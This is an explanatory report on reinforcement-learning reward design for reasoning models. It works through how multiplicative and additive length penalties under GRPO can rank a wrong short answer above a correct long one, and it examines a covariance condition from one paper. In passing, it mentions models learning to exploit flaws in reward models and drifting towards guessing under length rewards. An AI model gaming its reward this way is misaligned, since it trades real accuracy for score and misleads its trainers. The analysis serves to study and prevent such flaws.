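# Multiplicative reward shaping and when a length penalty ranks a wrong short answer above a correct long one

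## How reasoning models are rewarded for correct and short answers

Multiplicative reward shaping trains a reasoning model to answer correctly and briefly. The designer scores each answer for correctness, then multiplies that score by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. Designers can also combine the two aims in other ways, and the choice matters because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, even when the designer would prefer something else.

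A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, a trace or a trajectory. We call it the reasoning path, z, which is all the text the model produces between reading a question and giving its answer. We measure its length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 13,213 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

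Every token uses computation and memory and adds delay. Feng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Models*, point out that the delay matters most in tasks that require a system to react in real time, such as driving. They add that errors can also accumulate over a very long reasoning path and lead to a worse answer than a shorter path would.

### Training against an answer checker

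In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that earned more. For mathematics and code, a program can calculate the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method. A template makes the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and for programming problems a compiler runs the model's code against test cases. The reasoning itself is not graded. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *APR* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after they have learned from raw text.

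The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers (64 in that first paper, 16 for DeepSeek-R1) and the checker marks them all. GRPO then turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which makes all of them more likely next time if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. A nearly complete solution with one slip at the end therefore gets the same advantage as a hopeless one. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this problem as its starting point.

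If a group of four answers gets marks of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean mark is 0.5. The deviations from the mean are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Each squares to 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. Adding 10 to all four rewards doesn't change the advantages. If all four answers are right, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

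### Why training on correctness alone tends to lengthen answers

The marks 1, 1, 0, 0 do not measure length. Yet when DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correctness and correct formatting, its answers grew steadily longer. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same run, and the longer answers contained more checking, reconsideration and alternative approaches. At least some of the added length probably helped the model answer correctly.

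Han and colleagues give a neat account of the mechanism. An answer ends when the model emits a special stop token. Making the ordinary tokens of an answer more likely makes stopping less likely at each of those points, while making the stop token more likely does the reverse. Adding up these pushes over a group of N answers whose marks have standard deviation σ, they get

net pressure towards length = N × σ × (average length of correct answers − average length of wrong answers)

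Suppose the two correct answers in the group of four have 6,000 and 2,000 tokens, and the two wrong ones have 1,000 and 5,000. The correct answers average 4,000 tokens and the wrong ones 3,000, so the pressure is 4 × 0.5 × 1,000 = +2,000, and the model drifts towards longer answers. If the correct and wrong labels were swapped, the pressure would be −2,000. On this account, GRPO amplifies whatever link between length and correctness already exists in the model's own attempts, so answers get longer when the extra reasoning in longer attempts makes them more likely to be correct.

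That result depends on Han and colleagues giving every token in the group equal weight. The original GRPO formula first averages over the tokens inside each answer, which *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies as a source of bias. The two wrong answers above both have an advantage of −1, but the averaging spreads it over 1,000 tokens in one and 5,000 in the other, so each token of the longer answer is penalized a fifth as much. Consistent with this, *R²PO* (2026) reports that on 100 grade-school problems, early GRPO training lengthened wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295 on average and left correct ones at 212. A 14-token increase on such a small sample is weak evidence.

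Li and colleagues use the term length inflation for growth in answer length without a proportional gain in quality. Their own GRPO run shows this clearly on MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems, where the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew by a quarter, from 3,994 tokens per answer to 5,006, while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On the harder 2024 AIME, the same run shortened answers from 13,213 tokens to 11,079, and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. The 16,384-token limit on training answers may explain part of this shortening, because an answer that reaches the limit before its conclusion usually gets no reward.

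Answers tend to get longer with training, but not always. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a model that handles images and text wrote longer answers under GRPO and shorter ones under a related algorithm, GSPO, when only the loss function differed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove the length of answers about sound recordings towards zero, as the model learned to answer without reasoning.

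### Three ways to put length into the reward

Where answers do become needlessly long, the obvious remedy is to make length part of the reward. Here R is the correctness reward and η is an efficiency factor, a positive number that falls as the path gets longer. (Li and colleagues call the length term S, but this report uses S for something else.) For the worked group, η = 1 − length ÷ 10,000. The correct answers, at 6,000 and 2,000 tokens, have η = 0.4 and 0.8. The wrong ones, at 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, have η = 0.9 and 0.5.

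Additive shaping adds a weighted length term to every answer's reward, R + λη, where the weight λ sets how much brevity is worth. With λ = 0.5:

1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2; 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4; 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45; 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

A gated penalty subtracts for length only when the answer is correct. The reward is 1 − λ(1 − η) for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With the same λ:

1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7; 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9; 0; 0

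Multiplicative shaping takes the product, R × η, and needs no λ:

1 × 0.4 = 0.4; 1 × 0.8 = 0.8; 0 × 0.9 = 0; 0 × 0.5 = 0

Putting each set of rewards through the GRPO formula gives these advantages:

| Answer | Marks only | Additive | Gated | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.74 | +0.30 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.18 | +1.23 | +1.51 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
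| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.18 | −0.98 | −0.90 |

All three schemes give both correct answers higher rewards than either wrong one here. Only the additive scheme scores the two wrong answers differently, giving the short one the higher reward.

The long correct answer's weak +0.30 comes from the strength of the penalty, not from multiplication. With λ = 1, the gated scheme gives the long correct answer 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the short correct one 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the wrong ones 0, exactly as the product does. Li and colleagues show that a multiplicative factor and a gated penalty are always equivalent when marks can only be 0 or 1. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, state the common length-penalised reward as 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which matches the product here when γ = 0.0001. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient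 Reasoning*, study a cruder reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and within a length limit and 0 otherwise. They write it as a product, while Li and colleagues list it as a gated subtraction. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the worked group would score 0, 1, 0, 0, and the long correct answer would tie with the wrong ones.

Adding a length term to the reward is still more common than multiplying the reward by a length factor. Of the seven schemes that Li and colleagues tabulate, six add a length term, three of them only when a condition is met, and the seventh, their own, multiplies. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes length penalties as terms added to the reward, though it mentions a multiplicative variant, the "powered length penalty".

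Real schemes are often hybrids. The reward used to train Kimi k1.5, one of the six, can subtract points from a wrong answer for being long but never adds any for being short. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adds a penalty that begins only as an answer nears the maximum length. For correct answers, the penalty is smaller when fewer attempts solve the question, so the model has more room to think on hard questions. For wrong answers, the penalty doesn't vary with that share. Developers also use length penalties to control how much a model reasons. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with GRPO under different length penalties and context windows to produce three modes: one that answers without a reasoning path, one that reasons first, and one that reasons as much as it can.

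### Marks and grades

So far we have assumed a binary reward, where the checker returns 1 or 0. Many rewards are graded instead, and much of the disagreement over how to combine correctness with length depends on whether the reward is binary or graded.

Sometimes the designer can choose whether to give partial credit. Han and colleagues give a program 1 only if it passes all its tests; another designer might give it the fraction it passes. Essays and advice have no answer key, so developers use a reward model, another neural network trained to predict how good people would find a response. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests when it trained DeepSeek-R1, but not for mathematics and code, because it had seen models learn to exploit their flaws. For DeepSeek-V4 it kept simple checkers for tasks that are easy to verify, and for the rest had a model grade answers against a written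 rubric. In their chat experiments, Li and colleagues map a reward model's score to a range from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means as good as a reference answer. Length inflation is, if anything, worse in chat, because a reward model that favours long answers rewards padding directly. Plain GRPO lengthened one 8-billion-parameter model's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens per answer to 2,343.

A third kind of grade scores the path. If the model stops at the end of a path z and gives its final answer many times, the share of correct answers estimates the correctness likelihood L(z), the probability of a right answer after that path. A path that leads to the right answer seven times in ten has L(z) = 0.7, whereas marking a single finished answer gives only 0 or 1. The path's utility is this likelihood times the efficiency factor, S(z) = L(z) × η(z).

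When correctness is marked 0 or 1, multiplying it by a length factor gives every wrong answer zero and every correct answer a positive score, so length can only change the ranking among correct answers. When correctness is graded, a poor short answer keeps part of its score and can rank above a good long one. Gates also become harder to use, because someone has to decide what grade counts as correct enough to open them. A λ that is harmless when the correctness scores are 0 and 1 may be far too large when they are 0.70 and 0.75.

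Which combinations of correctness reward and length penalty rank a better answer above a worse one, and when? Keeping this order may not be enough, because GRPO encourages answers that score above their group's average and discourages the rest. A correct answer can score higher than every wrong one and still fall below that average.

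## When a correct long path scores below a wrong short one

When correctness is a matter of degree, multiplying it by a length factor can rank a wrong short path above a correct long one. In *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a product, S(z) = L(z) × η(z), as the utility in their theory. They concede in an appendix that if η falls too steeply, a path that reaches the right answer can have a utility "lower than that of an incorrect but brief path". They treat this as a limit on their main theorem, which needs correctness and utility to rise together, and say that a moderate penalty avoids it. They give no threshold, but one is easy to derive.

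### How strong the penalty has to be

The efficiency factor in Chen and colleagues' method is a power law:

η(z) = (base length ÷ path length)^α

The base length is the average length of the paths the model writes for that question without help, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0, length makes no difference. A path of the base length has η = 1. Longer paths have η below 1, and shorter paths get a bonus because their η is above 1.

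Now take two paths for the same question, where A is longer than B and more likely to lead to the right answer. The order reverses when

L(A) × η(A) < L(B) × η(B)

Dividing both sides by L(B) × η(A) gives

L(A) ÷ L(B) < η(B) ÷ η(A)

In words, reversal occurs when the ratio of the two likelihoods is smaller than the ratio of the two efficiency factors. This is true of any positive η. With the power law the base length cancels, and the right-hand side becomes (length of A ÷ length of B)^α. Taking logarithms gives the value of α at which the two paths tie:

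critical α = ln(L(A) ÷ L(B)) ÷ ln(length of A ÷ length of B)

Any larger α reverses the order.

Suppose the base length is 2,000 tokens. Path A takes 8,000 tokens and leads to the right answer nine times in ten. Path B takes 500 tokens and leads to the right answer three times in ten. At α = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues use in training:

η(A) = (2,000 ÷ 8,000)^0.5 = 0.5, so S(A) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

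η(B) = (2,000 ÷ 500)^0.5 = 2, so S(B) = 0.3 × 2 = 0.60

The path that fails seven times in ten scores higher. At α = 0.25, the efficiency factors are about 0.71 for the long path and 1.41 for the short one. Their utilities are about 0.64 and 0.42, so the correct path ranks first again. The critical α is ln 3 ÷ ln 16 = 1.099 ÷ 2.773 ≈ 0.40, where both paths score about 0.52.

A sixteenfold difference in length is a lot for two attempts at one question, but smaller reversals need much less. This table gives the critical α for some milder cases:

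| A is more likely to be right by a factor of | A is 2 times as long | A is 4 times as long | A is 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

If doubling a path's length raises its chance of being right from 0.75 to 0.9 (a factor of 1.2), the longer path still scores below the shorter one at α = 0.5.

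For given lengths and a given α, the ranking depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, not their difference. Raising the likelihood from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1.1, so if the correct path is twice as long, any α above 0.14 ranks the wrong answer higher. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 multiplies it by 3, so the correct path can withstand the same length penalty as if the likelihood had risen from 0.3 to 0.9. A strong penalty is therefore most likely to reverse the ranking when a longer path fixes the last few errors on easy questions, because the likelihood is already high and can only rise by a small factor.

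If path B can never lead to the right answer, L(B) is 0 and no α can make B score higher than the correct path. The "incorrect but brief path" in the warning must therefore still have some chance of success.

### Limits on the length factor

Chen and colleagues clamp η between 0.5 and 2.0 for stability. The model occasionally produces an abnormally short output, which makes the ratio of base length to path length so large that this one sample dominates the update. In the example above, a five-token output without the clamp would have η = 20, and a 3% chance of being right would give it a utility of 0.6.

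The clamp also limits when the order can reverse. The ratio η(B) ÷ η(A) cannot exceed 2.0 ÷ 0.5 = 4, so a path more than four times as likely to be right as another always scores higher, whatever their lengths or α. The two example paths are exactly at the clamp's two limits, but 0.9 is only three times 0.3, so the clamp doesn't prevent the reversal. If B's likelihood were 0.2, its utility would be 0.4 and A would win. Raising α doesn't change the limit of four, but it lets smaller differences in length reach it. At α = 1, paths of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens are far enough apart to do so.

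A limit of four on the ratio between length multipliers is still loose. A short path that is right 30% of the time can score 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, while a long path that is always right scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Other length factors can vary much less between answers. Li and colleagues use η = 1 ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ the group's average length). No answer can be longer than the whole group combined, so in a group of G answers the ratio of two efficiency factors stays below 1 + αG. Their chat experiments use graded rewards, with α = 0.00133 and G = 8, so the limit is about 1.011 and only responses whose scores differ by about 1% or less can change places. For mathematics they use α = 0.33 and groups of 16, which raises the limit to about 6.3, but the marks there are 0 or 1, so a wrong answer scores 0 at any length and cannot outrank a correct one.

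*SCOPE-RL* (2026) multiplies a quality score, which grades how useful a path's steps are, by a length factor, 1 ÷ (1 + α ln(N + 1)), where N measures the path's length. The inequality shows that shortening a path raises the product whenever quality falls by a smaller factor than the length factor rises. The paper's argument that the product makes shortening help only when quality is preserved is therefore too strong. With α = 0.5, chosen here for illustration, cutting N from 80 to 20 raises the length factor from 0.31 to 0.40, so the product rises unless quality drops by more than about a fifth.

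A length penalty can also reverse the order of answers graded on a coarse scale. *Read Before You Use* (2026) uses a language model to grade each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and trains on the grade directly. If the power law at α = 0.5 multiplied these grades, an answer graded 0.75 would outscore a perfect answer that was more than (1 ÷ 0.75)² ≈ 1.78 times as long. The paper's method instead subtracts a length penalty from the grade, which can also reverse the order. A perfect answer four times as long as the reference answer loses 0.5 and scores 0.5, below an unpenalised answer graded 0.75.

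### Reversals in published rankings

Researchers also use scores of this kind to rank finished models, and the reversal occurs in actual results. Chen and colleagues rank models by accuracy squared divided by average tokens. The square root of this score is accuracy ÷ √tokens, and taking a square root doesn't change the ranking, so the score ranks models exactly as an unclamped power law with α = 0.5 would.

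In reported results for 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, R1-VeriThinker answers 71.5% correctly with an average of 367 tokens and scores 13.91. Laser answers 91.8% correctly with an average of 645 tokens and scores 13.07. R1-VeriThinker ranks higher even though it gets more than three times as many problems wrong. The critical α for this pair is ln(91.8 ÷ 71.5) ÷ ln(645 ÷ 367) ≈ 0.44, just under the 0.5 implicit in the score.

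The gap is wider in *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies accuracy by an exponential factor that falls from 1 for the model with the shortest average answers to e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 for the one with the longest. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-30B got 86.67% right with an average of 17,888 tokens and scored 9.79. SmolLM3-3B got 30.00% right with an average of 13,136 tokens and scored 11.44. Qwen3-30B was 2.9 times as accurate, but SmolLM3-3B's length factor was 3.4 times as large (0.381 against 0.113).

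Its answers are only 1.36 times as long, but the penalty is large because it stretches the range of lengths among the compared models over the full scale from 1 to 0.05. With an exponent of −1 instead of −3, the scores would be about 42 and 22, and the order would be right. Bounhar and colleagues use the score only for comparison, and trained their own models on 0-or-1 rewards with no length term.

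### Marking answers right or wrong

When a checker marks finished answers right or wrong, every wrong answer scores 0, so no α can rank it above a correct one. Arora and Zanette (2025) rely on this in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. They give a wrong answer 0 and a correct one 1 − αf, where f rises from 0 to 1 with length and α is now a weight below 1. They point out that correct answers, "even if long, are always preferred to incorrect ones".

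But training also changes how a model approaches a question, and the model has to take an approach before it knows whether the answer will be right. Suppose that thinking at length always gives the right answer, with η = 0.5, and that thinking briefly gives the right answer 60% of the time, with η = 1. The average rewards are

long: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

brief: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Training that maximises average reward favours the shorter approach, so accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. The average of many 0-or-1 marks is the probability of being correct, so the inequality applies to approaches as well as to graded paths. Here, the accuracy ratio, 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67, is smaller than the ratio of the length multipliers, 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

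GRPO can produce this shift even when every correct answer scores above every wrong one. For example, a group of ten might have five long answers, all correct, and five short ones, three of them correct. The rewards are 0.5 for each long answer, 1 for each correct short answer and 0 for each wrong one, with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Each long answer is 0.05 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.14. Because of this sign reversal, training discourages all five long answers although they are correct. Three short answers are 0.45 above the mean and two are 0.55 below it, so their deviations sum to +0.25, while those of the long answers sum to −0.25.

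The length penalty lowers accuracy on questions of middling difficulty. With these numbers, the brief approach has the higher expected reward whenever it is right more than half the time, so the model gives up accuracy by choosing it unless it is always right. If it is right only 40% of the time, the long approach has the higher expected reward.

*Thinkless* (2025) trains a model to choose explicitly between short and long reasoning with a control token. The trained model answers simple questions without a long reasoning path and uses long reasoning more often on AIME problems. These results match what the arithmetic predicts at the two extremes of difficulty, but they don't show what happens in between.

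Arora and Zanette prove that their reward preserves accuracy, but their proof doesn't cover this choice. They assume, in a setup they call "highly simplified", that the model can give any response any probability and that every question has at least one correct response available. The best policy is then to give the shortest correct response every time. In the example, the model would write only the brief answers that turn out right and earn 1 on average. A model that can't tell in advance which brief attempts will succeed can't follow that policy.

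However, their reward limits how much accuracy can be traded for brevity. A correct answer always earns between 1 − α and 1, so a short approach can earn a higher average reward than a long one only if it is right more than 1 − α times as often. They trained with α from 0.05 to 0.4. At 0.05, the reward can favour giving up at most one correct answer in twenty, and at 0.4, at most two in five.

Another way to protect the long approach is to penalize errors. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) does this because, with 0-or-1 rewards and limited space, a guess always has a higher expected reward than no answer, and a length reward makes the model drift towards guessing faster. If a wrong answer scores −1 and the length factor applies only to correct answers, the brief approach averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while the long one still averages 0.5. The brief approach now has to be right more than 75% of the time to win.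 Under GRPO, the penalty works only alongside the length factor, because without that factor rewards of 1 and −1 give exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0.

### Multiplying a negative score

Penalizing errors works only if the length factor doesn't multiply the penalty. If the designer scores errors −1 and then multiplies every score by η, the shortest errors get the largest penalties. In the earlier group of four, with correct answers of 6,000 and 2,000 tokens, wrong ones of 1,000 and 5,000, and η = 1 − length ÷ 10,000, the rewards are 0.4, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.5. GRPO gives the 1,000-token error an advantage of −1.25 and the 5,000-token error −0.66, whereas both had −0.90 when errors scored 0. Training therefore pushes errors to grow longer.

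The ranking of approaches can also reverse in the opposite direction from before, so that a long approach scores above a brief one that is right more often. If an approach is right with probability p, its average score is (2p − 1) × η. When p is below one half, this average is negative, and a smaller η raises it. A long approach that is right 10% of the time with η = 0.5 averages −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4, while a brief one that is right 25% of the time with η = 1 averages −0.5.

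Robotics researchers have run into the same problem. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, using an algorithm that multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the robot breaks a safety limit. Any penalty inside the reward shrinks with it, so penalties weaken just when the robot breaks the limit, and under the strictest limits they vanish. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by rewriting every penalty as a bounded reward that is never negative. Li and colleagues' mapping of reward-model scores to the range from 0 to 1 has the same effect for language models.

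GRPO's original formula also penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, because it averages over tokens, which in effect multiplies the advantage by 1 ÷ length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may explain part of the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds that the effect occurs only when the group contains at least one correct answer.

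Some rewards encourage longer wrong answers by design. The reward in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, to make the model think for longer when it is less likely to be right. Every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one, and among correct answers, shorter ones score higher. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) has a similar aim and reports that Qwen3-14B's correct answers got shorter during training while its wrong ones got longer.

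Selection could explain part of the second trend. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which tend to draw longer answers. *Boosting LLM Reasoning* argues that selection instead makes wrong answers shorter on average, because the long failed attempts at newly solved questions no longer count among them. Whatever the cause, a designer who multiplies by η to save tokens probably doesn't want wrong answers to get longer.

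### The score that Chen and colleagues train on

The score in Chen and colleagues' training runs differs from the utility in their theory. For each question, the model writes four paths after seeing only the question and four more after seeing the reference answer too. They take each path from the second set, strip off its final answer, and compute ln L(z), the log of the probability that the model would give the right answer after that path without having seen it. They subtract a baseline, the average of the same quantity over the four unaided paths, replace any negative result with 0, and multiply by η:

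training score = max(0, ln L(z) − baseline) × η(z)

The subtraction is there to filter out paths that look good only because the model knew the answer. It also changes where reversal can happen. Let m be the likelihood whose logarithm equals the baseline, a kind of average for the unaided paths. A path then scores ln(L ÷ m) × η if L is above m, and 0 otherwise. For the two example paths, with α = 0.5:

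| m | Score of A (L = 0.9, η = 0.5) | Score of B (L = 0.3, η = 2) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | B |
| 0.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 | B |

A path that is no more likely to be right than the model's usual attempt gets nothing, however short it is. The plain utility lacks this protection. Reversal is still possible among paths that beat the baseline, and on hard questions, where m is low, it can happen more easily than under the utility. At m = 0.1, the critical α for these two paths drops from 0.40 to ln 2 ÷ ln 16 = 0.25.

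The clamp's guarantee also stops holding, because the clamp now limits the ratio of the logarithmic gains rather than the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose m is 0.05, A's likelihood is 0.9 and B's is 0.2, so A is 4.5 times as likely to be right. A scores ln 18 × 0.5 ≈ 1.45 and B scores ln 4 × 2 ≈ 2.77, so B ranks higher.

The paper's formal objective doesn't have this quirk because it adds ln η to ln L. The sum is ln S, which ranks paths exactly as the utility does. Chen and colleagues chose to multiply instead because they found multiplication more stable.

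They then turn the scores into advantages within each group and use only the paths with a positive advantage to train the model to write such paths unaided. At m = 0.1, a group of two paths like A and two like B has a mean score of 1.65. Both A paths score below the mean, so the model learns to imitate only the B paths, which are wrong seven times in ten.

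## The condition that keeps correctness and utility rising together

Chen and colleagues train on paths that the model writes after seeing the reference answer, because a model that sees only the question rarely writes a path that is both correct and short. They argue that no reward can teach the model to write such paths if they never appear among its attempts. Showing the model the answer should make these paths common enough to learn from.

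Their Proposition 1 shows that this raises the average utility of the sampled paths if L(z) and S(z) have non-negative covariance over the paths that the model writes unaided. Covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

### How seeing the answer raises correctness

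Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, had already used answers this way to train models on questions too hard for them, without trying to shorten the paths. They start from the idea in cognitive science that explaining why something is the answer is often easier than finding it. To test this, they collected 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, had got wrong in all eight attempts, then gave it each answer and asked it to derive the reasoning. For more than half of the questions, GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent, with no sign that the model had known the answer.

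One question was which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant delivers. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power on the assumption that water is always flowing. When given the correct answer, geothermal energy, it wrote that hydroelectric output varies with place and season, while a geothermal plant can run continuously.

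The theory behind this is short. Let π(z) be the probability that the model writes path z after seeing only the question, and let E[ ] stand for an average over such paths. E[L] is then the model's overall chance of answering correctly. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the right answer changes the probability of each path to

q(z) = π(z) × L(z) ÷ E[L]

This is the answer-conditioned distribution, which both papers call the posterior. Paths that lead to the right answer more often than average become more common. If the model answers correctly 5% of the time, a path with L = 0.9 becomes 18 times as common.

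The average likelihood over the reweighted paths is

E_q[L] = sum of q(z) × L(z) = E[L²] ÷ E[L]

Subtracting the original average gives the gain:

E_q[L] − E[L] = (E[L²] − E[L]²) ÷ E[L] = Var(L) ÷ E[L]

A variance is never negative, so conditioning on the answer never lowers expected correctness, and leaves it unchanged only if every path is equally likely to succeed. In the earlier example, path A has L = 0.9 and path B has L = 0.3. If the model writes each half the time, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.6 = 0.15. After conditioning, path A makes up three-quarters of the sample, and expected correctness rises from 0.60 to 0.75.

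### Adding length

Lin and colleagues use L itself as the utility of a path. Chen and colleagues multiply it by η, and the guarantee disappears. The derivation starts the same way, with the average utility of the reweighted paths:

E_q[S] = sum of q(z) × S(z) = E[L × S] ÷ E[L]

Subtracting the average utility of the unaided paths gives

E_q[S] − E[S] = (E[L × S] − E[L] × E[S]) ÷ E[L] = Cov(L, S) ÷ E[L]

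E[L] is positive as long as the model has some chance of answering correctly. The gain in utility therefore has the same sign as the covariance, which proves Proposition 1 and its converse. If the covariance is negative, showing the model the answer lowers average utility. These steps don't use the fact that S is L times η, so the same formula holds for any other score.

At α = 0.5 the two example paths had utilities of 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B. With equal odds:

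E[L] = (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.6

E[S] = (0.45 + 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.525

E[L × S] = (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.60) ÷ 2 = 0.2925

Cov(L, S) = 0.2925 − 0.6 × 0.525 = −0.0225

Expected utility changes by −0.0225 ÷ 0.6 = −0.0375, falling from 0.525 to 0.4875. Conditioning on the answer still makes path A more common, but A now has the lower utility.

### Why one reversed pair does not settle it

Chen and colleagues write that once a steep penalty reverses a pair like this, L and S "will exhibit a negative correlation". That is right when there are only two paths, but it doesn't follow when there are more, because the covariance depends on all of them.

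Suppose the model also writes a third path, C, which never leads to the right answer and so has L = 0 and S = 0. If all three are equally common:

E[L] = (0.9 + 0.3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.4

E[S] = (0.45 + 0.60 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.35

E[L × S] = (0.405 + 0.18 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.195

Cov(L, S) = 0.195 − 0.4 × 0.35 = +0.055

Path A still scores below path B, but the covariance is positive. Expected utility rises by 0.055 ÷ 0.4 = 0.1375, from 0.35 to 0.4875. The final figure is the same as in the two-path case because conditioning on the answer removes C and leaves A and B in the same proportions. Only the starting point is lower. The improvement comes from discarding hopeless attempts, and it obscures the model's poor choice between A and B.

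If A and B remain equally common and C makes up a share r of all paths, the covariance is (1 − r) × (0.2925 − 0.315 × (1 − r)). This is positive once r exceeds 1/14, or about 7%, so very few hopeless attempts are needed. With three equally common paths and no clamp on η, A falls below B when the penalty strength α reaches about 0.40, but the covariance stays positive until α reaches about 0.98.

A second formula for covariance shows how each pair of paths contributes. If two paths are drawn independently, the covariance is half the average product of the difference in their likelihoods and the difference in their utilities. This product is negative for a reversed pair and positive for a correctly ordered one. In the three-path example, the product is 0.6 × (−0.15) = −0.09 for A and B, 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 for A and C, and 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18 for B and C. A negative covariance therefore requires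 at least one reversed pair, but a reversed pair doesn't guarantee it.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. It proves that reward errors that change how policies rank can be harmless or even helpful, and that errors that preserve the ranking can slow training. A ranking leaves out how large the differences are and how often the model produces each kind of answer, and both affect what it learns.

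### When the condition is certain to hold

The covariance can't be negative if average utility never falls as likelihood rises. Replacing each path's utility with the average over all paths of the same likelihood changes neither E[S] nor E[L × S], so the covariance stays the same. After this replacement, the more likely path in any pair has at least as high a utility as the other, so no pair contributes a negative product.

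Because S = L × η, the average utility of a group is its likelihood times its average η. The condition therefore holds if the average η never falls by a larger factor than the likelihood rises. This is the reversal inequality applied to averages instead of single paths. Individual pairs can still violate this inequality, so a rambling correct path may score below a brief doubtful one as long as correct paths in general don't. The three-path example shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, since utility there rises from 0 to 0.60 and then falls to 0.45.

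With marks of 0 or 1, the covariance condition holds automatically. Let p be the share of correct answers. A wrong answer has S = 0, and a correct one has L = 1, so in both cases L × S = S. Therefore

Cov(L, S) = E[L × S] − E[L] × E[S] = E[S] − p × E[S] = (1 − p) × E[S]

Neither factor can be negative, however steep the penalty. In the group of four from the first section, the products were 0.4, 0.8, 0 and 0. With p = 0.5 and E[S] = 0.3, the covariance is 0.15. Conditioning on correctness raises average utility by 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6, which is the average η of the two correct answers.

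### What happens when training favours utility

Proposition 1 reweights paths by correctness and measures utility. A designer who trains on utility needs to know the reverse: what happens to correctness when high-utility paths become more common. Suppose each path's probability changes in proportion to its utility, to π(z) × S(z) ÷ E[S]. The same steps, with L and S exchanged, give

change in expected correctness = Cov(L, S) ÷ E[S]

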